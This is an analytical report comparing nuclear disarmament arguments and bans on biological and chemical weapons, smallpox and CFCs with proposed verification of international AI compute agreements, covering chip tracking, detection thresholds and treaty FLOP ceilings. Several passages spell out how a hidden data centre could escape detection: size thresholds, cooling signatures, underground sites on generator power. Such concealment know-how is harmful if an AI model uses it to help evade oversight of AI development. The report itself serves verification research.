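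The number of warheads a country has can easily matter less than whether they would survive an attack. If a country stored 1,500 warheads in five depots, an attacker with ten hidden warheads could hit each depot twice. With the same 70% odds for each hit, the attacker would have a 62% chance of destroying all 1,500. A country with 100 warheads on submarines that the attacker could not find would lose none. Schelling (2005), in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, first published in 1960, argued that stability depends on how secure each side's retaliatory force is and how much either would gain by striking first, and has little to do with whether there are more weapons or fewer.

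A survivable stock also gives a government less reason to rearm on suspicion. Suppose the stock raises the government's payoff from 0 to 0.4 when its rival builds and it does not, because new weapons would no longer give the rival a monopoly. The government would then start building only if it thought the chance that its rival was doing so was above 67%. Without the stock, that threshold was 29%. The higher threshold means the government could wait for better information after an ambiguous report.

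However, supervision can make a stockpile less likely to survive an attack. Some proposals would separate warheads from missiles and keep them in internationally monitored stores. Schelling worried that this would give an attacker more ways to disable a weapon, by destroying the missile, the warhead or the route between them. Inspections would also reveal where the warheads were.

Blair and colleagues, who included retired Russian officers, are more optimistic. They simulated nuclear exchanges between American and Russian forces that were off alert, running each set of conditions at least 100 times. One group of silo-based missiles took hours to make ready, while a second, more varied group took weeks or months. An attacker used more warheads than it destroyed. Even with 500 warheads on each side, the attacker faced retaliation against more than 100 cities. The result supports a limit of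 a few hundred warheads, but it assumes that public estimates of weapon performance are accurate and that an attacker would respond rationally to the threat of retaliation.

### Could the ability to rebuild deter by itself?

The American writer Jonathan Schell agreed that the knowledge would survive and thought that this made abolition possible. In his 1984 book *The Abolition*, he proposed "weaponless deterrence", in which states would have no nuclear weapons but could keep regulated preparations for making them. If one country broke the ban, the others would rearm too and cancel its advantage, so no country would gain by going first. Schell wrote that "factory would deter factory". His plan would eliminate the weapons and hold the means of making them at a managed level.

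The 1946 Acheson-Lilienthal Report, an early American plan for international control of atomic energy, is a precedent for this idea. It proposed spreading internationally run nuclear plants across several countries. If a government seized the plant on its territory, others could seize theirs.

According to Ford, Waltz replied that only the weapons that factories produce can deter. An aggressor might also capture territory while its victim was still rebuilding its weapons, then count on the victim not to start a nuclear war to get it back. Ford adds that the winner of a rebuilding race would have a strong reason to attack the loser's facilities unless they were invulnerable. For weaponless deterrence to work, factories must therefore be able to survive an attack just as much as an arsenal must, and a factory is probably harder to hide or move than a missile.

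Ford is not persuaded by the idea's defenders. The defence analyst Michael Mazarr thought it highly unlikely that states would plan to launch their weapons as soon as they had reassembled them, but Ford doubts that official doctrine would restrain a government facing defeat with a temporary nuclear monopoly. Blair suggested that forces already back on alert would stabilize the rest of the race to rearm. Ford replies that if alert weapons are stabilizing, that is a reason to keep them in the first place.

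Schell's later writing shows that the stability of zero depends heavily on who cheats. In *The Power of Abolition*, he conceded that if the violator were a country such as Russia, only a return to nuclear armament could stop it. A year later, in *Reaching Zero*, published in The Nation, he wrote that the threatened countries' conventional forces would surely suffice. That is plausible against a small state but hard to reconcile with his Russian example. He also saw a "smooth continuity" between a few hundred weapons and none, since the ability to respond never quite disappears. This is true if the other countries can rebuild within days of a violation, but if they need months, the violator has a nuclear monopoly in the meantime.

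Schelling himself considered something similar. Former nuclear powers might make clear that they would promptly match any rearmament. If a crisis came anyway, they might agree to build small deterrent forces together, under the inspections already in place for disarmament. He said only that this "might, just might" work. Rivals on the edge of war would have to negotiate the agreement and come to trust it very quickly.

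Some supporters of abolition dislike weaponless deterrence for other reasons. Ford reports that the German political scientist Harald Müller opposes it as a permanent arrangement because it would encourage people to keep thinking nuclear war could come at any time, and because it would preserve organisations with an interest in preventing complete abolition.

### Would states that reached zero want to rearm?

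Müller objects mainly that Schelling removes nuclear weapons from today's world and leaves everything else as it is. He argues that governments that thought war likely enough to need nuclear weapons would never agree to zero and would stop at 50, 100 or several hundred. Müller expects governments to go lower only in small steps, with each step building trust and bringing stricter inspection. By the time they reached zero, the major powers would have worked hard to settle their disputes.

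Müller also thinks that hiding a useful capability is much harder than putting plutonium in a freezer. A government would have to guard the material against theft and keep experts who practised turning it into weapons quickly. The guards, buildings and staff would leave traces, and inspectors would have more access than they do now because states would have demanded it before disarming. This is a good answer to the freezer example, but it is less reassuring about a few finished warheads left over from an old arsenal, which would need guards and maintenance but not a programme for building new ones.

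Müller argues that great powers would have a growing common interest in preventing other states from acquiring nuclear weapons as they disarm. A government with a large arsenal may tolerate an ally's nuclear ambitions to gain an advantage over a rival, but a government with few weapons or none has more to fear from any new nuclear state. Schell likewise found it unimaginable that Russia and China would let Iran build a bomb while they were giving up their own.

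Another reply, Alex Bollfrass's *Freezer Burn, Part II* (2009), comes from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington group that supports arms reductions. Bollfrass doubts that a handful of nuclear weapons would win a war. They are good at destroying cities, but he argues that wars end when armies lose. In the American Civil War, Atlanta burned and Richmond fell, yet the fighting stopped only once the Confederate armies were surrounded and facing defeat. He also expects a disarmed world to have an enforcement system that would answer rearmament with a swift conventional attack. Governments would weigh these drawbacks before rebuilding, and he thinks only the United States and Russia could hide enough material to stay close to having a weapon.

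The only nuclear monopoly so far gives mixed evidence about how decisive a few weapons would be. Japan surrendered days after the United States destroyed two of its cities with atomic bombs, though historians dispute how much the bombs contributed. The American monopoly lasted until 1949 but did not get the Soviet Union to leave Eastern Europe. A few weapons may be less decisive than Schelling feared. But a government that cannot retaliate may still give way to a threat against its capital, even if its army could fight on.

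Both replies rely heavily on the good relations that would have made disarmament possible. Bollfrass treats better relations between the United States and Russia as a given in a disarmed world, but relations can get worse again. Reppy and Kelleher began their project on nuclear reductions in early 2014. By 2017, after Russia had annexed Crimea and North Korea had carried out a string of nuclear tests, they judged the outlook for disarmament less favourable than when they started. An agreement on zero would have to survive such changes long after the leaders who signed it had left office.

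### The transition to low numbers

Keeping a few weapons also has difficulties, which Reppy and Kelleher explored in five workshops between 2014 and 2016. The world's stock of warheads had fallen from more than 64,000 in 1986 to about 8,900 in 2016, not counting those awaiting dismantlement, and most were still American or Russian. Reppy and Kelleher's starting point for low numbers is 500 deployed warheads each for the United States and Russia, which would leave the two countries clearly ahead of everyone else and still able to destroy each other.

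Below that level, other countries matter much more. Most other nuclear states had between 100 and 300 warheads in 2016, and some were adding to them. Blair and colleagues proposed that the United States and Russia go down to 500 each if the other nuclear states cut their arsenals by half. They found it hard to imagine either country going below 1,000 while China's arsenal was growing.

A limit that is safe between two countries may not be safe among three. If three countries each had 100 silo-based missiles and two of them attacked the third together, they could aim two warheads at every silo. At the earlier odds, only nine missiles would survive, too few to pass even the ten-city test. Rivalries also overlap. Pakistan sizes its forces against India, which has to think about China as well, so no single limit suits all three.

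Missile defence makes small arsenals less secure because it can stop some of the retaliation. Blair and colleagues found that up to 100 advanced interceptors on each side would not upset deterrence at 1,000 warheads. At 100 warheads, the 28 missiles that survived in the earlier example could face 100 interceptors. The analyst George Lewis, whose work Reppy and Kelleher summarise, concludes that unless states cap the spread of missile defences, arsenals will become unstable when the largest powers go below 500. States that doubted their ability to retaliate would be tempted to build more warheads. A low limit on weapons would therefore probably need a limit on defences too.

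Keeping arsenals permanently small might also encourage more countries to build nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty gives a few countries a special status, and Reppy and Kelleher suggest that joining them could become more attractive as the gap between large and small arsenals narrows. A country with 20 warheads matters more beside one with 100 than beside one with 5,000. American allies might also want their own weapons if they lost confidence in US nuclear guarantees. Reppy and Kelleher conclude that a fixed balance is the wrong goal and that institutions need to be able to adapt when technology or politics changes.

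### What the case for a few weapons assumes

The case for keeping a few nuclear weapons depends on four assumptions, which may not hold for other technologies such as AI.

1. **A few weapons are decisive against a country that has none.** If a small monopoly brings little military or political advantage, hiding weapons or winning a race to rebuild is worth much less.
2. **Rebuilding is fast.** It has to be fast enough for a country to finish before others can stop it. If everyone can rebuild equally fast, Schell's form of deterrence works better. The greatest danger comes when one country is well ahead of the rest.
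3. **Hiding is easy.** A cheat must be able to conceal finished weapons, or the material and staff to make them, from inspectors with much greater access than they have today.
4. **The retained stock does not endanger its owner.** The protection it gives has to outweigh the risk of accident, theft, unauthorised use or a launch in response to a false alarm.

Schelling and Waltz say little about the fourth assumption, and American experience gives reasons to doubt it. In 2007 a bomber crew unknowingly flew nuclear missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana, and the base they had left did not notice the missiles were missing for 36 hours. In 2012 three activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, broke into the Y-12 nuclear complex in Tennessee and went undetected for two hours. A smaller stock, kept off alert, would reduce these dangers but not remove them.

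Even a low annual risk becomes serious if countries keep the weapons indefinitely. A 0.5% chance each year of an unintended nuclear war would add up to about 22% over 50 years. Nobody knows the true annual risk, or what it would be in a disarmed world where governments had plans to rebuild their weapons.

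## What happened when other dangerous technologies were banned or kept in small amounts?

The great powers have never tried giving up nuclear weapons, so Schelling and his critics had to argue mostly from scenarios. There is a record for some other dangerous technologies. Since the 1970s governments have banned biological and chemical weapons, phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and confined the smallpox virus to two laboratories. None of these arrangements eliminated the technology or material completely, and governments or companies have secretly broken at least three of them.

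| | Biological weapons | Chemical weapons | Smallpox virus | Ozone-depleting chemicals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Forbidden** | Developing, making or keeping them | Developing, making, keeping or using them | Holding live virus outside two laboratories | Making CFCs for uses that release them, worldwide from 2010 |
| **Retained** | Agents for medical and protective work, with no fixed limit | Up to one tonne per country of the most dangerous agents | Stocks in Atlanta and in Koltsovo, Russia | Essential uses such as inhalers, and raw material for other chemicals |
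| **Checks** | No inspectorate | International inspectors | Visits by the World Health Organization (WHO) | National reports and independent air measurements |
| **Cheating** | Soviet Union | Syria and Libya; Russia accused | No proven secret stock, but strong suspicion about the Soviet Union | Producers in eastern China; others unidentified |
| **How it came to light** | An accident and defectors | Attacks, laboratory samples and changes of government | A defector's account | Air measurements |
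| **What followed** | An admission, but no lasting inspections | Partial disarmament, then suspension of Syria's voting rights | Continued retention | A crackdown and a fall in emissions |

### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975. It bars members from keeping biological agents in types or quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", a clause quoted in *Biological weapons*, a guide from the UN disarmament centre UNRCPD. A laboratory may therefore grow anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine. The treaty sets no numerical limit for such work, so a violation can depend largely on what the laboratory intends.

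Nobody inspects countries for violations of the Biological Weapons Convention. UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention* (2022), a brochure from the UN's disarmament office, lists a duty to consult other members when problems arise. Members can also complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block action. The United States had already given up its own biological weapons in 1969, partly because it had nuclear weapons and doubted that germs would be much use in battle. It could therefore accept a ban it had no good way of checking.

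The Soviet Union helped write the treaty and then broke it with a secret programme that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Many worked for Biopreparat, an organisation that outwardly developed medicines and vaccines. The treaty's exception for protective work made this cover plausible, because the same equipment can grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a weapon.

The first strong public evidence of the Soviet biological weapons programme came from an accident in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this credible. Ten years later Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain and described the programme. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged it in 1992, almost two decades after it had begun to expand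 despite the Biological Weapons Convention.

Russia, Britain and the United States then agreed to allow visits to one another's sites, but the visits soon stopped, and foreign experts never got into Russia's main military biological laboratories. Members of the convention spent six years negotiating an inspection system. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would miss cheats and expose commercial and defence secrets. Members will next review the convention in 2027.

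The Soviet case is evidence that a large weapons programme can stay hidden for a long time under a ban with a vague exception and no inspectors. It does not show that the Soviet Union cheated because the permitted level was zero, since without inspections it could have exceeded a higher limit just as easily. The treaty survived, and the United States did not resume making biological weapons when it learned of the violation. Its nuclear arsenal made this restraint much easier, because a Soviet lead in biological weapons did not leave it defenceless.

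### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1997, has its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Members declared their stockpiles and destroyed them while inspectors watched. The United States destroyed its last chemical munition on 7 July 2023 at a plant in Kentucky, which completed the destruction of all declared stocks, 72,304.34 tonnes in total (OPCW, 2023).

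Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the United States declared nearly 30,000 tonnes of chemical weapons and Russia about 40,000, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*. The convention gave them ten years to destroy these weapons, but the United States needed extensions and took 26. The agreement survived the delay, probably because inspectors could see that the remaining weapons were under guard and that their number was falling.

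The treaty also lets countries keep a small, managed amount. A country may hold up to one tonne in total of the most dangerous listed agents, such as sarin and mustard gas, for research, medicine or protection against chemical attack. It must make most of this in a single small facility open to inspection. One other facility may make up to 10 kilograms a year for protective work. Unlike the exception in the biological treaty, these limits are numerical, so an inspector who finds two tonnes doesn't have to prove their intended use. A tonne of nerve agent is still dangerous, but it is a tiny fraction of what Russia or the United States once held.

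Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and foreign ships had taken them away by mid-2014. But inspectors found traces of undeclared agents, and the government kept changing its account. In 2017 a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people, and investigators from the UN and the OPCW held the government responsible.

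The convention's members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, but this did little to produce the missing information. Inspectors got much better access only after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. The OPCW then said that more than 100 undeclared places might have been involved in the programme. Similarly, in Libya, the government that replaced Muammar Gaddafi in 2011 declared mustard-gas shells that he had hidden from inspectors.

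Even confirmed destruction can leave doubts about a major power. The OPCW certified in September 2017 that Russia had destroyed its declared chemical weapons stockpile. Less than six months later, attackers in Salisbury, England, used a nerve agent from a family developed in the Soviet Union against the former spy Sergei Skripal. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied it. DW's *US destroys remaining chemical weapons stockpile* lists Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan as the four countries still outside the Chemical Weapons Convention.

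In the same article, Paul Walker of the Arms Control Association says the destruction of the American stockpile shows that countries can ban a weapon of mass destruction with political will and a good verification system. That fairly describes what happened to the declared stocks. Syria declared less than 2% of the world total, and whatever it hid was probably smaller still, enough for an atrocity but nowhere near enough to match the old arsenals.

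### Smallpox virus

Smallpox killed up to 30% of the people it infected. After the World Health Organization (WHO) declared it eradicated in 1980, laboratories around the world destroyed their samples of the virus or handed them over. Two collections remain, one at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and the other at VECTOR, a Russian state laboratory in Koltsovo, Siberia.

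Governments intended this to be temporary. WHO first planned to destroy both collections in 1993 (Grant, *WHO punts on smallpox*). In 1994, a WHO committee of ten experts unanimously concluded that the dangers of keeping the virus outweighed its value for research (Kreeger, *Smallpox Extermination Proposal Stirs Scientists*). In 1996, the World Health Assembly, where WHO's member governments meet, set a new date of June 1999 (WHO, *Smallpox*).

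That date passed too. In 2002 the Assembly authorised "further, temporary, retention" in its resolution *Smallpox eradication*, and said it would set another date when research allowed governments to agree on one. The Moscow Times' *Russia Can Keep Smallpox* (2011) reported that the United States and Russia proposed waiting five more years before discussing a date, and that the Assembly settled on three after Iran led the opposition. According to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*, the Assembly endorsed retention again in 2024 and plans its next review by 2029, 36 years after the first deadline for destroying the stocks.

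Those who want the remaining smallpox virus destroyed worry most about accidents and theft. The last person known to have died of smallpox was Janet Parker, a medical photographer who caught it in 1978 in a British university building that housed a smallpox laboratory. Iran also argued that scientists could develop vaccines and antiviral drugs without the live virus. Campaigners complained that researchers kept finding new reasons to continue their work. The People's Health Movement pointed out in its *Statement on Agenda Item 10.2 (D)* that the number of projects was going up, even though a major review in 2011 had found the approved programme close to its end.

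Supporters of keeping the smallpox virus want drugs and vaccines ready in case somebody else has it. The BMJ's *World Health Assembly votes not to destroy smallpox virus* reported in 2005 that Georges Benjamin, head of the American Public Health Association, thought the chance of a stock outside the two laboratories was "not zero, but low". He was nevertheless sceptical about keeping the virus.

By 2022 regulators in the United States, Europe and Russia had approved two smallpox antivirals that came out of this research, and governments told WHO that the work had also helped in outbreaks of mpox, a related disease, according to WHO's *Progress reports* (2025). It is less clear how much of this required live smallpox virus. American regulators approved one of the drugs, tecovirimat, based on its effects in animals infected with related viruses. WHO's advisers recommend using as little live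 smallpox virus as possible to develop new diagnostic tests.

Inspectors have found the known smallpox stocks well guarded. After its visit to the Atlanta laboratory in April and May 2026, WHO (2026) reported no problem that needed immediate correction. WHO is supposed to inspect each laboratory every two years, but its *Biosafety inspection reports* show no visit to the Russian laboratory between February 2019 and October 2023. Inspecting these two sites also can't reveal stocks kept elsewhere. In 2014, staff clearing a storeroom near Washington found six forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s, and tests showed that two still contained live virus.

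VECTOR, one of the two authorised holders, was part of Biopreparat. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, said the Soviet Union had turned smallpox into a weapon while publicly supporting its eradication. Supervising a named holder may work well in a known building but still miss what the same government does elsewhere.

Destroying the remaining stocks of smallpox virus might no longer eliminate it permanently, because advances in genetics may allow a laboratory to remake it. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in the 1990s. In 2018 researchers at the University of Alberta described making horsepox, a related virus, using DNA bought from a commercial supplier. In 2021 WHO advisers noted that a laboratory in one country had rebuilt the virus that causes COVID-19 from its published sequence before that country had any cases. WHO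 restricts who may make or hold smallpox DNA, but it relies on governments and DNA suppliers to apply its rules.

If a skilled laboratory could recreate smallpox, that would support arguments both for keeping the two collections of the virus and for destroying them. Destroying them would no longer guarantee that the virus was gone, so the world would still need drugs against it. But researchers would also have less reason to keep live virus if they could make it again in an emergency. Destruction would still remove a supply that someone could steal, but it would leave the ability to recreate the virus, just as deleting an AI model leaves the ability to rebuild it.

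### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once common in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. They rise into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments phased out CFC production in stages, and by 2010 they had ended it worldwide for uses that release the chemicals. They could grant exemptions for essential uses, mainly asthma inhalers, and these shrank as companies developed inhalers without CFCs.

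Governments report their own CFC production to the UN, so a cheat could easily hide production by leaving it out of the report. But CFCs escape into the air, which anyone can sample. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) reported that the amount of CFC-11, one of the most important CFCs, in the air fell only about half as fast from 2012 as it had before. Old foam still leaked CFC-11, but with no new production the leak should have been shrinking and the amount in the air should have been falling faster.

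The researchers estimated that CFC-11 emissions had risen from about 54,000 tonnes a year in 2002–2012 to 67,000 tonnes in 2014–2016. Changes in upper-atmosphere winds might account for up to half of the apparent rise, but they couldn't explain why the gap between concentrations in the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by 50%. This suggested a new source in the northern hemisphere. CFC-11 levels at an observatory in Hawaii also began to rise and fall with industrial pollutants from eastern Asia, which they had not done before 2012.

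Old foam was unlikely to be the source of the CFC-11, because it would have had to leak at twice the rate of 15 years earlier. Montzka and colleagues concluded that somebody was probably making CFC-11 without reporting it.

Other scientists used measurements from two sites in eastern Asia and wind patterns to trace much of the increase to the Chinese provinces of Shandong and Hebei, according to *Factsheet for two papers that will appear in Nature* (2021) from NOAA, the US government's ocean and atmosphere agency. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, also approached Chinese foam makers, and 18 companies admitted using the chemical. China began inspections but found little illegal production compared with what the air measurements implied.

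CFC-11 emissions nevertheless fell quickly. *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2021) estimates them at 52,000 tonnes in 2019, which was 18,000 tonnes less than in 2018 and close to the level before the violation. Eastern China accounted for about 60% of the decline compared with 2014–2017, with a margin of error from 30% to 90%. Nobody has identified all the other sources, because large parts of the world have no suitable monitoring stations.

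Scientists took more than five years to report the violation, and emissions returned to their old level about a year later. How quickly they fell probably depended on China's willingness to act. CFC-11 was useful for making foam, but it mattered little to the country's security and had legal substitutes. A government might have been much slower to close a secret weapons laboratory. The correction was also incomplete, because foam made with the illegal CFC-11 may hold between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes of the chemical, which will leak out over many years.

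A legal exception to the Montreal Protocol may do more damage than the illegal CFC-11. The Protocol leaves out ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) explains that governments allowed this because they assumed only about 0.5% would escape. About 3.6% now escapes, and use of these raw materials grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). If current rates continue, the ozone layer outside the polar regions will recover about seven years later than it otherwise would. By contrast, Montzka and colleagues expected little lasting harm from the illegal CFC-11 as long as production stayed down.

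### How far the comparison with AI goes

None of these cases tests the argument that keeping a few weapons makes cheating less attractive. Countries kept microbes and nerve agents to develop medicines and protective equipment, not to threaten retaliation in kind, and the most powerful countries had nuclear weapons for deterrence. Nuclear deterrence may be one reason the bans survived serious violations. If secret biological weapons had given the Soviet Union a decisive advantage over every country that complied, other governments might well have started rebuilding theirs.

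The cases are more useful for showing how exceptions change over time. The inhaler exemption shrank because companies had a clear task and found a substitute. Smallpox research has no such end point, since scientists can always look for a better drug, and the laboratories that do the research also advise on whether to continue it. An agreement that let a few companies keep dangerous AI models "for defence" would have the same problem unless it specified in advance what would end the permission. The raw-material exemption is also a warning, because governments based it on an estimate of leakage and didn't tighten it when the estimate became badly wrong.

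These four technologies are also a poor sample of dangerous technologies. Governments tend to ban what they can do without, and people mostly study the agreements that governments managed to conclude. Nobody can count the violations that remain undiscovered. The record therefore probably makes bans look easier to reach, and better respected, than they would be for a technology that governments consider vital.

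AI differs from all four in how hard it is to rebuild, how visible it is and how useful it is. Replacing a chemical arsenal takes factories, tonnes of material and years of work, but anyone with one hidden copy of an AI model can duplicate it almost for free, so a small violation can grow. An observatory in Hawaii could detect illegal CFC-11 because the gas drifted there through the air. A data centre is visible from outside, but it emits nothing that would let a distant scientist identify the model running inside.

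Of the differences between AI and these earlier technologies, the difference in usefulness varies most from one AI capability to another. Banning AI help with biological weapons would mean giving up about as much as countries did under the weapons treaties. For automated AI research, the closest comparison is CFCs, because companies made money from them. But those companies could switch to other chemicals and keep selling refrigerators, and a company that wants AI to do its research has no similar substitute.

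## Is a ban easier to verify than a limit?

A ban is easier to verify than a limit for AI chips that inspectors already know about. If a data centre may not run its chips at all, inspectors only have to confirm that the power is off. If it may do some kinds of work, they have to find out what the chips are computing, and how much. A ban has no such advantage for hidden chips, and may even be harder to verify, because the less computing a rule allows, the smaller the secret facility that can break it.

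A complete ban would make evidence easier to interpret. A photograph of a working AI server would prove a violation, whereas under a limit the server might be legal. A legal AI industry also makes cheating easier to hide, because chip deliveries and large electricity bills no longer look suspicious. Vaccine research provided similar cover for the Soviet biological weapons programme. But a limit gives owners a reason to cooperate. A company that can keep using its chips after declaring them loses little by being honest, while one that expects to lose a billion-dollar data centre has a strong reason to hide part of it.

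Most proposed AI bans are partly limits, because they let companies keep running existing models. Inspectors would therefore have to search for hidden chips and also monitor the permitted ones.

### Three jobs for inspectors

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) of the Existential Risk Observatory divide the work of verifying such agreements into three jobs for inspectors: keeping monitored chips within the rules, bringing newly made chips under monitoring, and finding undeclared existing chips. They compared eight proposals and found that the proposals focus more on the first job than on the other two.

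Koopmanschap and Barten expect that inspectors could control monitored chips. Every AI chip would be kept in a supervised building, where inspectors could use tamper-proof cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and repeat some of the declared work to check that the operator had described it honestly. The researchers are confident mainly because, as a last resort, inspectors could cut the power to the whole building if doubts remained.

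New chips are also fairly easy to follow, because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all the advanced processors, three firms produce the high-speed memory they need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could track each chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. If tracking failed, governments could stop production. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today, because it would be too large and complex.

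*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) includes both a ban and a limit among its options for chip factories. Governments could shut a factory down in a way that others can verify, or inspect it to ensure that it makes only a permitted number of chips or only authorised designs. Outsiders could check a shutdown without going in, because an idle factory uses little power and receives few deliveries. Checking a production limit requires people inside who can recognise a forbidden chip.

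Finding undeclared chips is the hardest of the three jobs because they may be at a site inspectors don't know about. At a known site, inspectors can keep looking until they are satisfied.

### How small a data centre can outsiders find?

Koopmanschap and Barten measure facilities in H100-equivalents. One unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. They consider what an outside observer could notice about facilities of four sizes.

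| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | If nobody hides the facility | If the operator hides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | Easy to find | Difficult to hide, but nobody can fully rule it out |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Mostly detectable, mainly by satellite | May escape detection |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Hard to tell from an ordinary commercial building | Harder still |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | No distinctive outward sign | No distinctive outward sign |

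Cooling equipment accounts for much of the difference. A facility with 10,000 chips fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large water chillers. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings with less than about 18,500 square metres of floor space have a cooling tower, so a row of them beside a small building looks odd. A facility with 1,000 chips can use the kind of air-cooled chiller found on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. One with 100 chips fits inside a 12-metre container, and its air conditioners look like those on 43% of American commercial buildings.

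Electricity records have a similar weakness. A power company can notice a data centre that draws a steady 10 megawatts day and night, but cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills also draw steady loads. A data centre that draws 100 kilowatts is one of millions of mid-sized customers.

The researcher Joshua Clymer built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. In its test sample, the program found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Four is a tiny sample, but the result fits the analysis of cooling equipment.

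An operator who wanted to hide a large facility could put it underground and generate its own power. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, considers the Cheyenne Mountain Complex, an American military command centre inside a mountain. Its diesel generators could probably run about 10,000 advanced AI chips, using roughly one tanker of fuel a day. An operator could easily explain one tanker a day at a military base, but 200,000 chips would need 20, which satellites or informants would probably notice.

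Production figures give a rough idea of how many chips a cheat might have. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China, and the rest belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these chips, leaving about a million unaccounted for. An untraced chip isn't necessarily a hidden one, but a government that secretly gathered 1% of a million chips would have 10,000.

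Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. The facilities in Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres house only 15% of the 20.2 million chips, though the catalogue isn't meant to include small facilities. Inspectors with legal powers could locate many more chips by demanding sales records, building permits and interviews with the technicians who install cooling systems. These methods should work well when a government wants to find chips held by private owners in its own country, but they work less well when the government is hiding its own chips, because it controls the permits and can threaten the technicians.

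Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the 10,000-chip figure rests on a single analysis of public information, so intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller facilities. They also say the effects of deliberate concealment are very uncertain. Their estimates cover only specialised AI chips, not gaming hardware or ordinary processors, and they did not examine legal or commercial obstacles or how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. Those obstacles may stop an agreement before any technical limit does.

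### A treaty with a low ceiling

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty for the kind of halt that Barnett and Scher recommend. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. It would set a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of existing models, because between 50 and 100 of them already exceeded the 10^24 FLOP limit as of mid-2025.

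The draft requires every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a registered facility. In 2025 a set of 16 cost about $500,000, so the rule would affect very few individuals. Governments would have 120 days to hand over their first registers, which would list the location, type and number of the chips. They would update the registers every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

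A company planning a training run in the monitored range would have to give inspectors its code and training data. American and Chinese inspectors on site would both have to approve the run in writing and would check that it used only methods from an approved list. A new technical body would receive copies of the model on request and could pause training if the model showed worrying abilities.

The draft also allows *challenge inspections* of suspected sites at short notice. The host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, and until then officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles as they left. The country could erase a model in that time, but it could not move 10,000 chips unnoticed.

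A more serious weakness is that a challenge inspection needs a consensus of the treaty's Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. Both countries would keep gathering their own intelligence, and a refusal would look suspicious, but it would be weaker evidence than an inspection.

Other proposals set much higher ceilings. In Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban training above 10^25 FLOP. Miotti and colleagues would ban it above 10^27 FLOP and require licences from 10^25, as would Aguirre. The highest ceilings are therefore a thousand times the lowest.

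### What the ceiling means for inspections

The lower the ceiling on training computation, the more often inspectors have to look and the smaller the hidden facilities they have to find. Suppose each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful floating-point operations (FLOP) per second, about 40% of an H100's top speed at a common level of precision. Then 10,000 chips reach 10^24 FLOP in about three days and 10^26 FLOP in about 290 days.

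| Ceiling (FLOP) | Time to reach it with 10,000 chips | Chips needed to reach it in one year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 3 days | 80 |
| 10^25 | 29 days | 800 |
| 10^26 | 290 days | 8,000 |
| 10^27 | 8 years | 80,000 |

If inspectors visited a 10,000-chip site every three months, its operator could finish about 30 forbidden runs between visits under a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. Under a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP, the operator could not finish one between visits, and inspectors would have about three chances to notice a run in progress. A low ceiling therefore calls for continuous monitoring of large sites, which Scher and colleagues' draft requires. The 90-day updates to their register are useful only for tracking where the chips are.

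Small sites need much less attention. A run of 10^24 FLOP would take about five years on 16 chips, so a yearly visit would be enough to catch it. Scher and colleagues calculate two years, because they assume that the chips use faster, less precise arithmetic and achieve 50% of their top speed. Either way, breaking the ceiling with a single unregistered set of chips would be impractical. A cheater might try to link many small sets instead, so the draft treats chips that work together as one group even if they are in different buildings.

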